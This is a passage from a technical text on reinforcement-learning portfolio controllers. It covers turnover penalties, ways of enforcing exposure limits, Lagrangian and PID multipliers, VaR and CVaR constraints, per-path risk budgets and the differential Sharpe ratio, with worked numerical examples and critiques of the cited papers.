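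The second charge can be deliberate, since an institution may want less trading than costs alone would justify. The institution should then keep the cost estimate and the penalty separate, as section 1 explained. The price-impact model in *SciPhy Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization* derives the cost of moving the market from quantities such as the bid-ask spread, volatility and average daily volume. An institution can check such an estimate against its own trading records, but it can't check the penalty that way, because the penalty reflects a decision about how much trading to allow.

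*Hierarchical Reinforced Trader (HRT)* (Zhao and Welsch, 2024) describes a stock-trading system that restrains trading in four ways. One part of the system decides whether to increase, reduce or hold each of 89 Nasdaq stocks, and another decides the size of each trade. The simulator deducts 0.1% of the amount traded, the reward for sizing subtracts a turnover penalty from the return after those costs, and a hard limit caps daily turnover. The reward for choosing directions also falls with the share of stocks traded, which works like a fixed charge. Zhao and Welsch choose their risk-penalty coefficients by performance in 2019, the validation year. Coefficients chosen this way may improve results, but they don't measure the cost of trading or a limit in a mandate, so if real costs fell by half, nobody could tell from the turnover coefficient how far to lower it.

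A turnover penalty can also be too small. The reward in *AlphaZeroBeta* divides the portfolio's return relative to the market by the portfolio's volatility, then subtracts 0.001 times turnover. The published code listing uses returns before costs. If daily volatility is 0.5%, the penalty is equivalent to a trading cost of 0.001 × 0.5%, or 0.0005% of the amount traded. The backtest charges between 0.05% and 0.30%. At that volatility, the training penalty is at least 100 times smaller than the backtest's trading costs, so it barely discourages small trades.

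### A penalty for trading too little

Because an ordinary turnover penalty falls with every trade the controller avoids, training can end with weights that hardly change. Khubiyev and colleagues wanted to prevent this, since such a strategy resembles buy-and-hold and ignores short-term signals. Their band penalty charges for average turnover outside a stated range:

penalty = λ × [max(0, turnover − upper bound) + max(0, lower bound − turnover)].

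They set λ to 1 and the lower and upper bounds on turnover to 0.3 and 1.0. The upper bound allows trades worth the whole account at each daily rebalancing without penalty. A turnover of 1.2 gives a penalty of 0.2, a turnover of 0.5 gives none, and a turnover of 0.1 gives 0.2.

The upper bound resembles a limit that a mandate might contain. The lower bound is meant to make the controller use the available signals, but a controller can satisfy it without using them. Suppose the target in the one-asset example stays at 50%. Alternating between 35% and 65% gives an average turnover of 0.3 with the smallest loss of reward, only 0.00135 per period, while staying at the target incurs a penalty of 0.3. At a trading cost of 0.1%, a daily turnover of 0.3 costs about 11% of the account per year in a market that trades every day. If a network settles on nearly constant weights because its forecasts are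 too weak to cover trading costs, that is the right decision, and the lower bound makes the strategy worse.

The band penalty is also a soft limit. One model that Khubiyev and colleagues trained with it had a turnover of only 0.04 in their test.

### Outputs that respect an exposure limit

Exposure limits can be stricter because a program can apply them to the weights before it sends any orders. Suppose a network's raw output is 120% in asset A and −60% in asset B, while the mandate caps gross exposure at 100%. The common methods turn this output into quite different portfolios:

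| Method | A | B | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output | 120% | −60% | 180% | 60% |
| Tanh on each weight | 83% | −54% | 137% | 30% |
| Softmax | 86% | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Clipping each weight to ±100% | 100% | −60% | 160% | 40% |
| Scaling down to 100% gross | 67% | −33% | 100% | 33% |
| Projection onto the permitted set | 80% | −20% | 100% | 60% |

**Tanh** is an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. It limits each position but not their sum, so 30 stocks could still have a gross exposure of almost 3,000%. The curve also flattens near its ends. At a raw output of 3, the weight is 99.5%, and a small change in the output moves the weight only 1% as much as it would near zero. A controller that has wrongly learned to take the largest possible position therefore gets a very weak signal to reduce it.

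**Softmax** makes every weight positive and all weights sum to 100%. This suits a fund that may not sell short, but it turns the short position in B into a long one. The controller can hold cash only if cash is included as an asset. Softmax still allows the portfolio to concentrate in one asset, and its gradient shrinks as that asset's weight approaches 100%.

**Clipping** cuts any weight that exceeds its limit down to that limit. Beyond the limit, the learning signal is zero because a small change in the raw output doesn't change the trade. Clipping can also conflict with other rules, such as a requirement that the weights total 100%. If three weights of 70%, 20% and 10% have a limit of 40% each, clipping leaves a total of 70%. Rescaling the weights to total 100% raises the first to 57%, which breaks the limit again.

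**Projection** finds the permitted portfolio closest to the raw output. For the gross limit in the table, it shrinks each position by 40 points. If B's raw position had been −10%, projection would have set it to zero. At the boundary, the controller still gets a signal about how to divide the permitted exposure between assets, but none about whether its total raw exposure should have been larger or smaller. *AlphaZeroBeta* describes its final step as a projection that also produces sparse portfolios, but its code listing only scales the weights down, which leaves small positions in place.

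**Action masking** sets the probability of forbidden actions to zero, and works when the controller chooses from a short list of actions. Suppose a policy gives buying a probability of 50%, holding 30% and selling 20%, and a purchase would break the exposure limit. The program sets the probability of buying to zero and rescales the others to 60% and 40%. As long as the program identifies forbidden actions correctly, the controller can never take one. But the controller learns nothing about buying in that state, so its preference there means little if the institution later relaxes the limit. Saidd's currency simulator instead lets the policy choose an illegal action and replaces it with "hold". If the program still records the original choice, training credits buying with the reward from holding.

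Another approach is to build the limit into the network. Ni, Li and Forsyth (2024), in *Optimal Multi-period Leverage-Constrained Portfolios*, do this for funds that may sell short up to a set share of their wealth. In a 130/30 fund, long positions can total at most 130% and net exposure is 100%, so short positions can total at most 30%. The network's last layer squeezes its raw outputs into a bounded range with an S-shaped function and converts them into weights that satisfy both rules. Training can use ordinary gradient methods because every output is a permitted portfolio. Ni and colleagues prove that such a network can approximate any permitted strategy as closely as desired. But training may not find the best strategy, and the S-shaped function still shrinks the gradients near the ends of its range.

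Even this guarantee applies only at the moment of rebalancing. Suppose an account of $100 holds $130 of stock A and is short $30 of stock B. If A falls by 20% and B rises by 20%, the account is worth $68 and its long position is worth $104, or 153% of the account's value. The institution needs either a lower cap or a rule for trading between scheduled rebalancings.

A limit's formula also has to match the mandate's definition. Khubiyev and colleagues use a "leverage constraint" that caps the square root of the sum of squared weights at 1. For a portfolio of 30 long and 30 short positions of equal size, that constraint allows a gross exposure of up to 775%.

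A hard limit would sometimes break the method used to find the policy. Ideally, *SciPhy* would require every purchase to be paid for by a sale or from the cash account. But its policy draws trades from a mixture of normal distributions, which gives zero probability to the set of trades that meet this requirement exactly. The paper therefore penalizes the squared deviation from the budget and records any remaining gap as cash entering or leaving the fund. A fund with no outside source of cash could not carry out every trade that this policy selects.

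### Training on trades that never happened

Applying a limit after the network has chosen its action can make the training program learn from noise. Suppose the limit is 100% and the policy's raw output averages 150%, varying by about 10 points for exploration. Nearly every output is above the limit, so the simulator almost always executes 100%. Raw outputs of 140% and 160% lead to the same trade, and any difference in their rewards comes from chance price movements. PPO still makes the output with the higher reward more probable, so the policy drifts at random. It almost never tries 90%, even if 90% would earn more.

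Some algorithms have a critic that estimates the value of each action, and they change the policy in whichever direction raises that estimate. If the program stores the raw action, the critic learns that a position of 150% earned a reward that came from a position of 100%. It may then wrongly estimate that 170% would be better still, which moves the policy further outside the limit. No executed trade can correct this error because the simulator never executes 170%.

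*AlphaZeroBeta* may have turned its 100% limit on gross exposure into a fixed position size. Its code listing draws a raw output for each stock with a standard deviation of 0.1, applies tanh, subtracts the average so that long and short positions cancel, and scales the result down if gross exposure is above 100%. PPO trains on the raw outputs, which is mathematically valid because the later steps can be treated as part of the market simulator. But the random variation alone creates a gross exposure of about 240% across the 30 stocks of the Dow Jones index and about 4,000% across the 500 stocks of the S&P 500, so scaling reduces practically every training portfolio to exactly 100%. If the experiments followed this listing, the controller had almost no chance to learn to reduce its gross exposure in a dangerous market.

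Zhao and Welsch deal with the mismatch by including a feasibility layer in training. The layer first clips each proposed trade to fit the chosen direction, so that a stock marked "increase" cannot be sold. It then applies a limit on each stock and scales purchases down if they exceed the available cash or the daily turnover budget. The critic learns from the executed trade. To update the policy, the program calculates how changing the raw output would change the executed trade and therefore the critic's estimate.

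This prevents the critic from attaching rewards to trades that never happened, but it does not restore the signal that clipping removes. If the policy proposes to buy 8% of a stock and the limit leaves room for only 3%, a small change to the proposal still leads to a purchase of 3%. Scaling preserves more information, because a larger purchase of one stock leaves less money for the others and the update includes this trade-off. A designer could also subtract a small penalty on the gap between the proposed and executed trades. This would push proposals towards the permitted range without changing which executed trades are best, because the controller can always avoid the penalty by proposing the permitted trade.

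A hard turnover limit can also conflict with a drawdown limit. In section 2's example, an account with a peak of 100 and a floor of 80 falls from 100 to 90, and the cushion rule cuts the risky position from 50 to 30, a sale worth 22% of the account. With a turnover limit of 10% a day, the sale takes three days, and until then the position is larger than the rule allows. The feasibility layer that Zhao and Welsch describe scales down only purchases, so it doesn't delay such sales, but a day of heavy selling could exceed the turnover budget.

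### Risks that an exposure limit leaves open

A portfolio can satisfy a limit on net exposure and still move with the market. Market beta measures how much a portfolio tends to move when the market moves by 1%. Suppose an account is long 50% in technology stocks with a beta of 1.4 and short 50% in utilities with a beta of 0.7. Its net exposure is zero, but its beta is 0.35, so a 10% fall in the market would cost it about 3.5%.

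*AlphaZeroBeta* therefore adds a penalty of 0.5 times the correlation between the portfolio and the market to its rule that long and short positions cancel. The penalty seems to matter, since an otherwise identical controller without it had market correlations between 0.42 and 0.61, while the full version stayed between −0.02 and 0.15 across seven stock indices. But the formula uses the signed correlation, so a correlation of −1 would produce a bonus of 0.5 instead of a penalty. The results show no sign that the controller exploited this. One of the paper's comparison strategies avoids the problem by minimising the squared correlation.

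A controller can also lower its portfolio's correlation with the market by adding other risks, without reducing its beta. Suppose the market's daily volatility is 1% and a portfolio has a beta of 0.3. If its other risks have a volatility of 0.4%, its correlation with the market is 0.6. Raising those other risks to 1.2% reduces the correlation to 0.24, although the account would lose just as much from a market fall as before. A penalty on the squared beta would not reward the added risk.

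Removing market beta still leaves other shared risks. The technology and utilities account could reach a beta of zero by doubling its short position in utilities, but it would lose 5% if technology stocks fell by 10% while utilities and the wider market stayed flat. *AlphaZeroBeta* compares its returns with standard risk factors in six markets and reports market betas close to zero. But the returns depend on momentum, the tendency of recent winners to keep beating recent losers, with statistically significant loadings of 0.09 to 0.16 in every market. An institution may be willing to take this risk, but it should do so knowingly, since other funds may hold the same positions and sell them at the same time. The paper cites the forced selling by quantitative funds in August 2007 as evidence that market-neutral portfolios still carry shared risks.

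Exposure limits also don't account for liquidity. A $100 million fund with 5% in one stock holds $5 million of it. If the stock trades $1 million a day and the fund can sell a tenth of that volume without moving the price much, selling the whole position takes 50 trading days. A 5% position in a heavily traded stock might take minutes to sell, but it counts the same toward the limit.

A limit on weights does not cap risk either, because volatility and correlation can change while the weights stay the same. If ten stocks each make up 10% of a portfolio and each has a volatility of 20%, the portfolio's volatility rises from 10.6% to 18.1% when the correlation between every pair rises from 0.2 to 0.8. A hedged portfolio becomes riskier when correlation falls. With 50% long in one such stock and 50% short in another, volatility rises from 4.5% to 11.8% if their correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.3.

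One response is to scale the position by the target volatility divided by an estimate of current volatility. *Beyond Forecasting* (Pu and Zhou, 2026) tests rules of this kind in several markets. Simple scaling produced a volatility of 11.67% against a target of 10% on the S&P 500, 39.57% against 35% on Bitcoin, and 4.37% against 2% on USDT, a digital currency designed to keep a steady value. One likely reason for these overshoots is that the estimate comes from past returns, so it rises only after markets have become more volatile. A value-at-risk limit, which restricts the loss at a stated probability, depends on similar estimates.

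Pu and Zhou's system chooses between several estimators and scaling rules, and its volatility on the S&P 500 was 8.87%. Staying below the target can mean taking far less risk than the investor allowed. One of the rules they used for comparison had a volatility of only 6.73% on Bitcoin, against the 35% target.

Volatility scaling also needs a separate limit on gross exposure. With a volatility target of 10%, an estimate of 2% in a calm market would call for a position of 500%. A turnover penalty discourages the trades that volatility scaling requires. If estimated volatility rises from 10% to 20%, the position should fall from 100% to 50%, but a controller with a no-trade band of 10 points on either side of the target position would stop selling at 60%. The account would then run at a volatility of 12%, above its target, even if the estimate were correct.

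## Limits that hold on average, in probability or on every path

With an ordinary penalty, the designer chooses before training how much each point of drawdown or turnover lowers the objective. A mandate usually sets a limit instead. Because outcomes are random, the limit must also specify whether it applies to the average over many episodes, to all but a few percent of them, to the average of the worst few percent, or to every episode. The same numerical limit leads to very different policies in each case.

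### A budget for the expected cost

In a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, the current state and action determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost at each step and a budget d. The task is to

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π and C(π) is its expected total cost. For a trading controller, the cost could be turnover or squared drawdown.

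Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe the usual way to solve this problem. It combines the reward and the limit in one formula, the Lagrangian:

J(π) − λ × (C(π) − d).

Here λ is the multiplier, which is never negative. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes.
2. Calculate the average total cost per episode.
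3. Add K × (average cost − d) to λ, where K is a step size, and set λ to zero if the result is negative.
4. Adjust the policy to raise the reward minus λ times the cost.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as a learned price of breaking the limit.

The bet from section 2 shows how a budget differs from a fixed penalty. With a fixed penalty of 1/60 per squared point of drawdown, the best bet rose from 15% to 40% of the account when the chance of winning rose from 60% to 70%. Suppose the designer instead sets a budget of 90 for the expected squared drawdown, which is that of the 15% bet at the lower chance of winning (0.4 × 15²). At the higher chance, a 40% bet would have an expected squared drawdown of 480, well over the budget. Training therefore raises the penalty λ from 1/60 (about 0.017) to 0.038, and the bet shrinks to 17.3%. The bet stays above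 15% because the budget limits only the average squared drawdown, and losses are now less frequent.

A multiplier also corrects for mismatched units. If the designer multiplies every reward by ten, λ settles at ten times its old value and the best policy stays the same, whereas a fixed penalty would become ten times too weak. The units still affect how quickly λ reaches its new value. Stooke and colleagues largely removed this effect by rescaling the cost's influence on each policy update to match the reward's.

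*FR-LUX* (Zhang, 2025) trains a portfolio controller on a reward that subtracts a CVaR or drawdown term, whose weight stays fixed throughout training. Training adjusts two other weights, but these only restrain how much each update changes the policy and its trades.

The multiplier stops changing when training ends. If the live market produces larger drawdowns than the training market, nothing raises λ in response.

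### Overshoot and oscillation

Suppose the budget is 10 and the average cost starts at 20. The multiplier λ rises after every batch until the cost falls to 10. λ is then at its highest, so the policy keeps becoming more cautious and the cost falls well below 10. λ then shrinks, the policy takes more risk, and the cost rises above 10 again.

Stooke and colleagues observed overshoot or oscillation in most of the tasks they tried in Safety Gym, a set of simulations in which robots must reach goals without touching hazards. The proofs that the method eventually converges require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, so many policies along the way may exceed the limit.

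Their remedy comes from industrial control systems:

λ = K₁ × (current excess) + K₂ × (running sum of past excesses) + K₃ × (latest rise in cost),

where the excess is the average cost minus the budget, and λ is again zero if the formula gives a negative number. The ordinary multiplier has only the middle term. The first term weakens as soon as the cost starts to fall, which dampens the oscillation. The last term can raise λ before the cost reaches the limit. In the robot tests, the first term removed most of the oscillation while keeping rewards high. A much larger K₂ also removed it, but the robots earned less because λ swung between extremes.

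The running sum can grow too quickly if the limit is tight and the first policies far exceed it. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) replaces the sum with a weighted average of past excesses. Once training settles, however, this average equals the current excess, so λ can stay positive only if the cost stays above the limit. A running sum can keep λ positive even when the excess is zero.

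Breaching a risk limit in a trading simulator loses no real money. But if the designer stops training when risk is at the peak of an oscillation, the final policy exceeds the limit. A controller that keeps learning on a live account would breach the limit with real money.

### What an average limit permits

Suppose 90% of episodes have a maximum drawdown of 5% and 10% have one of 50%. The mean is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 50 = 9.5%, so the policy meets a 10% budget although one episode in ten is ruinous. Because the mean is below the budget, training lowers the multiplier. A policy with an 11% drawdown in every episode would exceed the budget, and training would push it to take less risk.

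An average limit can also encourage such uneven policies. Suppose an extra point of drawdown adds 2 points of expected profit in one episode out of ten, when the market is unusually favourable, and 0.5 points in the other nine. If the controller cuts drawdown by 1 point in each of the nine ordinary episodes, it can allow 9 more points in the favourable one without changing the average. It then gains 18 points of expected profit in the favourable episode and loses 4.5 across the other nine.

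Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, found a similar pattern in a simulated double pendulum. Policies trained with two standard methods for average limits put the task first from some starting positions and safety first from others. The average cost stayed within the budget, but costs varied widely between episodes, and some episodes resembled those of a policy trained without any limit. They also tested the three-term multiplier, which made training more stable, but the final policies performed about as well as those trained with the ordinary multiplier. The three-term multiplier solves the problem of oscillation but still limits only the average cost.

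Studies that report only average costs can't reveal this problem. Stooke and colleagues mainly measure violations by adding up the amounts by which the average cost exceeds the limit during training. The policy with a 9.5% average drawdown would add nothing to that total, even though it breaks the limit in 10% of episodes.

Small batches make the problem worse. In a batch of 20 episodes, there is a 12% chance that none has the 50% drawdown. The measured average is then 5%, and training lowers the multiplier further.

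### Limits on the probability of a loss

A limit on probability restricts how often a loss may exceed a threshold. Banks commonly use value at risk (VaR), the loss that an account exceeds with a stated probability, such as 5%.

Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, derive the best policy for an investor who maximises the expected utility of wealth on a future date. Wealth on that date must be at or above a floor with a probability of at least 1 − α. They assume continuous trading without costs, prices without jumps, and a complete market, in which the investor can in effect buy a separate payoff for every possible outcome.

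An example with three outcomes shows the mechanism. An investor with $100 maximises the expected logarithm of final wealth, and the interest rate is zero. The right to receive $1 costs $0.64 today for the good market, $0.21 for the poor market and $0.15 for the worst market. Money in the worst market is the most expensive relative to its probability. The VaR limit allows final wealth to fall below a floor of $90 with a probability of at most 5%.

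| Limit | Good market (80%) | Poor market (15%) | Worst market (5%) | Expected wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $125.0 | $71.4 | $33.3 | $112.4 |
| VaR | $119.3 | $90.0 | $31.8 | $110.5 |
| Expected loss | $113.4 | $90.0 | $56.7 | $107.1 |
| Floor in every market | $105.6 | $90.0 | $90.0 | $102.5 |

Under the VaR limit, a small shortfall counts the same as a large one, so the investor protects wealth in the poor market but not in the worst one, where protection is most expensive. Raising wealth in the poor market to $90 costs an extra $3.90, which the investor pays for by accepting less wealth in the other two markets. Wealth in the worst market falls from $33.3 to $31.8, so the limit makes the largest loss slightly larger.

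Basak and Shapiro prove that, whenever the VaR limit affects the investor's choice, the uninsured outcomes are the worst ones and have a total probability of exactly α, whatever the investor's preferences. The resulting strategy resembles insuring the whole account and then selling insurance against a severe crash. Before the horizon, an investor whose wealth is near the boundary between insured and uninsured outcomes can also hold more stock than someone without a limit, in the hope of recovering to the floor.

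Their alternative limits the present value of the expected shortfall below the floor:

E[ξ × max(floor − W, 0)] ≤ ε,

where W is final wealth and ξ is today's price of a dollar in each outcome divided by the outcome's probability. The third row of the table uses ε = $5. Every dollar of shortfall now counts, so the investor partly insures the worst market and ends with more there than an investor without a limit. The share of wealth in stocks also never exceeds that of the unlimited investor.

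In Basak and Shapiro's numerical examples, losses in the worst outcomes under the VaR limit were 101% to 110% of those of an investor with no limit. These losses were often two to ten times as large as under the expected-loss limit. A VaR limit therefore provides almost no protection against the worst losses.

The assumption that prices do not jump matters. When Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) add jumps in *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model*, the best policy moves towards insuring every outcome, which reduces the problem. But an investor who ignores or underestimates jumps fails to meet the VaR limit.

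Such limits can also affect prices if many investors have them. In the market model that Basak and Shapiro analyse, the limits raise volatility when the market is down and lower it when the market is up. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg build on that model in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices* and find that investors with these limits tend to reduce volatility.

### CVaR as an objective and as a limit

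CVaR takes the size of large losses into account because it averages the worst share α of outcomes. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula turns this into an ordinary optimisation problem. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, write it for a return x as

CVaR = the maximum over y of { y − (1/α) × E[max(y − x, 0)] }.

Suppose ten equally likely returns are −30, −10, 0, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10 and 12, and α is 20%. With y = −10, only the return of −30 is below y, by 20 points. The average shortfall is therefore 2, and dividing it by 0.2 gives 10. Subtracting 10 from y gives −20, the average of the two worst returns. No other y gives a higher value. For a fixed y, the formula contains only an ordinary average, so a program can train the policy in the usual way and adjust y between updates.

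If CVaR replaces expected profit as the objective and α is 5%, two policies with the same worst 5% of episodes score the same, even if one earns twice as much in the other 95%. Using CVaR as a limit instead restricts the worst outcomes while the controller still maximises expected profit.

*Dynamic Portfolio Optimization under CVaR Constraints* (2026) solves the version with a CVaR limit on final wealth. An inner search finds y. An outer search tries a multiplier, checks whether CVaR is above or below the limit, and halves the range of possible multipliers. The outer search avoids the gradual update's oscillation, but it has to solve the trading problem again for each multiplier, which would take a lot of computation for a large neural network. In the paper's numerical experiments, the limit mainly changed the bad tail of final wealth instead of shrinking all outcomes evenly.

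The limit also has to apply to the right quantity. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) uses a multiplier to limit the CVaR of a quantity measured at each step, such as a robot's speed. For a trading account, the same approach could limit the average loss on the worst 5% of days. An account that lost 0.5% every day for three months would meet a 2% limit despite being down 27%.

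CVaR is still an average, so a controller can meet a CVaR limit despite very rare, disastrous losses. If 1% of episodes lose the whole account and the rest lose 5%, the worst 10% lose 14.5% on average, which is within a 15% CVaR limit.

### Why few episodes guide CVaR training

Standard CVaR training runs a batch of episodes and learns only from the worst-performing fraction α. With 400 episodes and α at 5%, only 20 affect the update. Greenberg et al. (2022) point out in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* that this wastes most of the data and can prevent the policy from learning a good strategy.

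Greenberg and his co-authors illustrate what they call "blindness to success" with a maze in which a short route passes a zone that is guarded in 20% of episodes. An agent that meets the guard loses 32 points on average, while reaching the goal earns 16. The short route has the best average result, and a longer route has the best CVaR. But training uses only the worst 5% of episodes, and early on those are the ones that met the guard or never reached the goal. Training therefore never learns from the episodes that succeeded on the long route.

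Learning can stop completely if many bad episodes have the same result. For example, a trading simulator might close an account at a loss of exactly 20%. If a quarter of episodes end this way, the worst 5% all have the same return, and the standard update is zero. A bound proved by Greenberg and colleagues implies that, with batches of 400 episodes, the chance of learning resuming within a million updates is below one in ten million.

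Their solution begins with ordinary training on all episodes and gradually concentrates on the worst ones. It also generates difficult conditions more often and corrects for how often they really occur. This requires some control over the training environment, which a historical dataset does not allow. Luo and Delage instead add a term based on quantiles of the total return, so training can use every episode. They report better results than with standard CVaR training in tests where they could check whether the policy avoided risk.

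### A plan that changes halfway through

A policy that is best by CVaR at the start of the year may no longer be best by the same measure in July. Suppose the objective is the average of the worst half of outcomes, and an account gains or loses 20 points in the first half of the year with equal probability. The controller can then hold cash or take a bet with a 60% chance of gaining 10 points and a 40% chance of losing 10.

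When the controller plans in January, the worst half of outcomes consists of all the years that begin with a loss. Taking the bet after a loss raises the average in those years from −20 to −18, so the best plan includes it. If the controller recalculates CVaR for the rest of the year once the loss has happened, the worst half of the bet's outcomes consists of the 40% chance of losing 10 and a further 10% chance of gaining 10. That half averages −6, while cash scores 0, so the controller should now hold cash.

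This is time inconsistency, which arises because the tail in January contains different outcomes from the tail after the loss. In *Convergence of Neural Network Policies for Risk–Reward Optimization*, Chen and Dang study neural networks trained on objectives like this one. They describe the solution as a pre-commitment strategy, which is best as judged from the starting date and which the controller then follows whatever happens. Under their assumptions, the trained policy's value approaches the best possible value as the network and the training sample grow, so better training does not remove the inconsistency.

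A risk manager who recalculates CVaR in July would see the controller take a bet that is now unacceptable under that measure. Retraining in July could also change the policy, even if the market model stayed the same. The institution therefore has to choose the date from which it measures risk. The controller also needs its profit so far as an input because the best CVaR policy generally depends on history, as Luo and Delage note.

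### Limits on every path

The strictest version requires every episode to stay within the limit. Sootla and colleagues turn this into an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem by giving the controller its remaining risk budget as an input. The simulator subtracts the risk incurred at each step from this budget. The controller receives its normal reward while the remaining budget is zero or more, and a large penalty at every step once it is negative.

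A controller with an annual turnover limit of 500% that has traded 480% by October can save the remaining 20% for a valuable trade. If it could not observe the remainder, it would have to trade cautiously all year to stay within the limit. In Sootla and colleagues' double pendulum test, a policy without the remaining budget as an input used much less of its budget and performed the task worse. In a simpler pendulum test, removing the input made little difference because all episodes started in similar positions and used up the budget at similar rates.

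Drawdown does not accumulate in the same way, because it shrinks when the account recovers. The corresponding input is the cushion above the drawdown floor, described in section 2.

In the simpler pendulum test, three standard algorithms kept every test episode within the limit when they took the remaining budget into account. Methods that limited the average cost broke the limit in some episodes. In harder robot tasks, the new method still broke the limit in a few episodes. The average-limit methods broke it regularly but performed better on average. A CVaR limit on the worst 1% of episodes still left a significant number of breaches. These results all come from robot simulations and do not show how often a portfolio controller would break its limits. Tests also sample only some of the possible paths, so even 500 independent episodes without a breach are consistent, at 95% confidence, with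 a true breach rate of about 0.6%.

The mathematical guarantee also requires an infinite penalty for a negative budget, but training has to use a finite one, so enough expected profit can outweigh the risk of a breach. If a breach carries a total penalty of 200 points, a 0.1% chance of a breach lowers the expected objective by only 0.2 points, and the controller should accept it for 1 point of expected profit. Raising the penalty does not always help. In the double pendulum, increasing it to 100 reduced the number of breaches, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 produced more extreme episodes, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

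The penalty gives the controller no reason to limit further damage after a breach. Once the budget is negative, every action receives the same penalty, and the budget cannot recover because costs are never negative. A trading system would therefore need a separate rule for closing positions after a breach.

This method lets one policy serve several budgets. Sootla and colleagues trained a policy with random starting budgets between 5 and 100, then tested it successfully at specific budgets. An institution could use the same approach to tighten a limit without retraining the controller.

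Protecting every outcome reduces returns. In the three-market example, it lowers expected wealth from $112.4 to $102.5, while the VaR limit lowers it only to $110.5. A strict limit can also leave cash as the only permitted position, as it did in section 2 for an account with no cushion left. Several strict limits can conflict, as the drawdown and turnover limits did in section 3. Sootla and colleagues tested only one limit at a time.

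## Risk-adjusted ratios as objectives, and how they rise without skill

Penalties, multipliers and hard limits all treat profit and risk separately. A designer can instead train the controller on one number that combines them, usually the Sharpe ratio. Institutions use this ratio to compare strategies, so the controller is trained on a figure that managers will later see. But a controller can raise the ratio without any ability to predict prices.

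### Why a ratio does not split into daily rewards

Training maximises a sum of step rewards, but no fixed reward for a given return can match its effect on the Sharpe ratio, because that effect depends on all the other returns. After returns of 1% and 3%, a gain of 2% raises the ratio from 1.41 to 2.00, because it equals the mean and so reduces the standard deviation. The same gain lowers the ratio from 3.54 to 1.15 if the earlier returns were 0.4% and 0.6%.

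A more elaborate daily reward does not solve this. Suppose one policy has a mean daily return of 0.1% and a standard deviation of 1%, and another has 0.3% and 3%, so both have a ratio of 0.1. A controller that tosses a coin each morning to choose between them has a mean of 0.2% and a standard deviation of 2.24%, which gives a ratio of 0.089. If the trades don't affect later opportunities, any objective that adds up daily rewards scores this controller halfway between the two policies, so it can't match the ratio's ranking, which places the controller below both.

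The program could give the whole ratio as a reward at the end of each episode, but that reward would be as hard to learn from as the maximum-drawdown penalty in section 2.

### The differential Sharpe ratio

Moody and Saffell (1998), in *Reinforcement Learning for Trading*, reward each return by its effect on a moving version of the ratio. The program keeps a running average A of returns and a running average B of squared returns. After a return R, it updates both:

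new A = A + η(R − A)

new B = B + η(R² − B).

The number η sets how fast old returns fade. If η is 0.01, a daily return loses half its weight in about 69 days. The moving variance is B − A², so the moving Sharpe ratio is A / √(B − A²). When η is small, the change in this ratio is close to η times its derivative with respect to η at zero. A changes at the rate R − A and B at the rate R² − B, which gives

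D = [B(R − A) − ½A(R² − B)] / (B − A²)^(3/2).

D is the differential Sharpe ratio, and the controller receives it as the reward for that step.

The undiscounted sum of these rewards over an episode is roughly the change in the moving ratio from start to end, divided by η. With η at 0.01, the sum therefore depends mostly on the last few months. Moody and Saffell avoid this by adjusting the controller after every step, using only the latest reward and treating the old A and B as constants. An algorithm that maximises the total of D still has this problem.

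The reward also peaks at a certain gain and then falls. Its slope with respect to R is proportional to B − AR, which is zero when R = B/A. Since B is the variance plus the squared mean, the peak is at

R = mean + variance / mean.

With a daily mean of 0.1% and a standard deviation of 1%, this is 0.1% + 10%, or 10.1%.

| Return on the day | Differential Sharpe ratio | Downside version |
|---|---|---|
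| −5% | −6.35 | −10.86 |
| 0% | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| 1% | 0.91 | 1.36 |
| 5% | 3.75 | 7.07 |
| 10.1% | 5.05 | 14.36 |
| 15% | 3.85 | 21.36 |
| 25% | −6.05 | 35.64 |

A gain of 25% scores about as badly as a loss of 5%. The exact Sharpe ratio has the same peak, so the approximation does not cause this. Adding one return to any record with a positive mean raises the ratio most when that return equals B/A.

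A stock index almost never gains 10% in a day, so the peak rarely matters for a controller that trades one. It matters more for strategies that earn most of their profit from a few large gains, such as following trends or buying options. The peak also moves to smaller gains as the record improves. With a mean of 0.3% and the same standard deviation, the reward falls for gains above 3.6%.

Saffell (2005), in *Knowledge Discovery for Time Series*, studies an alternative that counts only losses as risk. The downside deviation is the square root of the average squared loss, with gains entered as zero, and the downside deviation ratio is the mean return divided by it. If Q is the running average of squared losses, the same derivation gives

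D = (R − ½A) / √Q for a gain, and

D = (R − ½A) / √Q − ½AR² / Q^(3/2) for a loss.

The reward now rises in a straight line with every gain. The table's last column assumes a downside deviation of 0.7%.

However, this reward becomes unstable when losses are rare. If the controller goes a year without a losing day and η is 0.01, √Q shrinks to 28% of its old value and each gain counts about 3.5 times as much. A strategy that earns small, steady gains between crashes therefore looks better the longer it goes without a crash.

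### A variance in the denominator

Doubling every position doubles both the mean and the standard deviation, so the Sharpe ratio doesn't change. Khubiyev and colleagues divide by the variance instead, to avoid unstable gradients when the variance is small:

objective = mean profit / (variance of profit + e),

where e is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They describe the result as scale-invariant, but it isn't. If all positions grow by a factor k, the objective becomes

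km / (k²v + e),

where m and v are the mean and variance at the original size. This is highest when k = √(e/v). The best position therefore has a standard deviation of exactly √e, however high the expected return. A constant that the programmer added for numerical safety becomes a volatility target.

For a portfolio with a daily standard deviation of 1% when fully invested, v is 0.0001. The best position is then 100% of the account if e is 0.0001, 10% if e is 0.000001 and 1% if e is 0.00000001. Measuring returns in percent instead of decimals, without changing e, makes each of these positions 100 times smaller.

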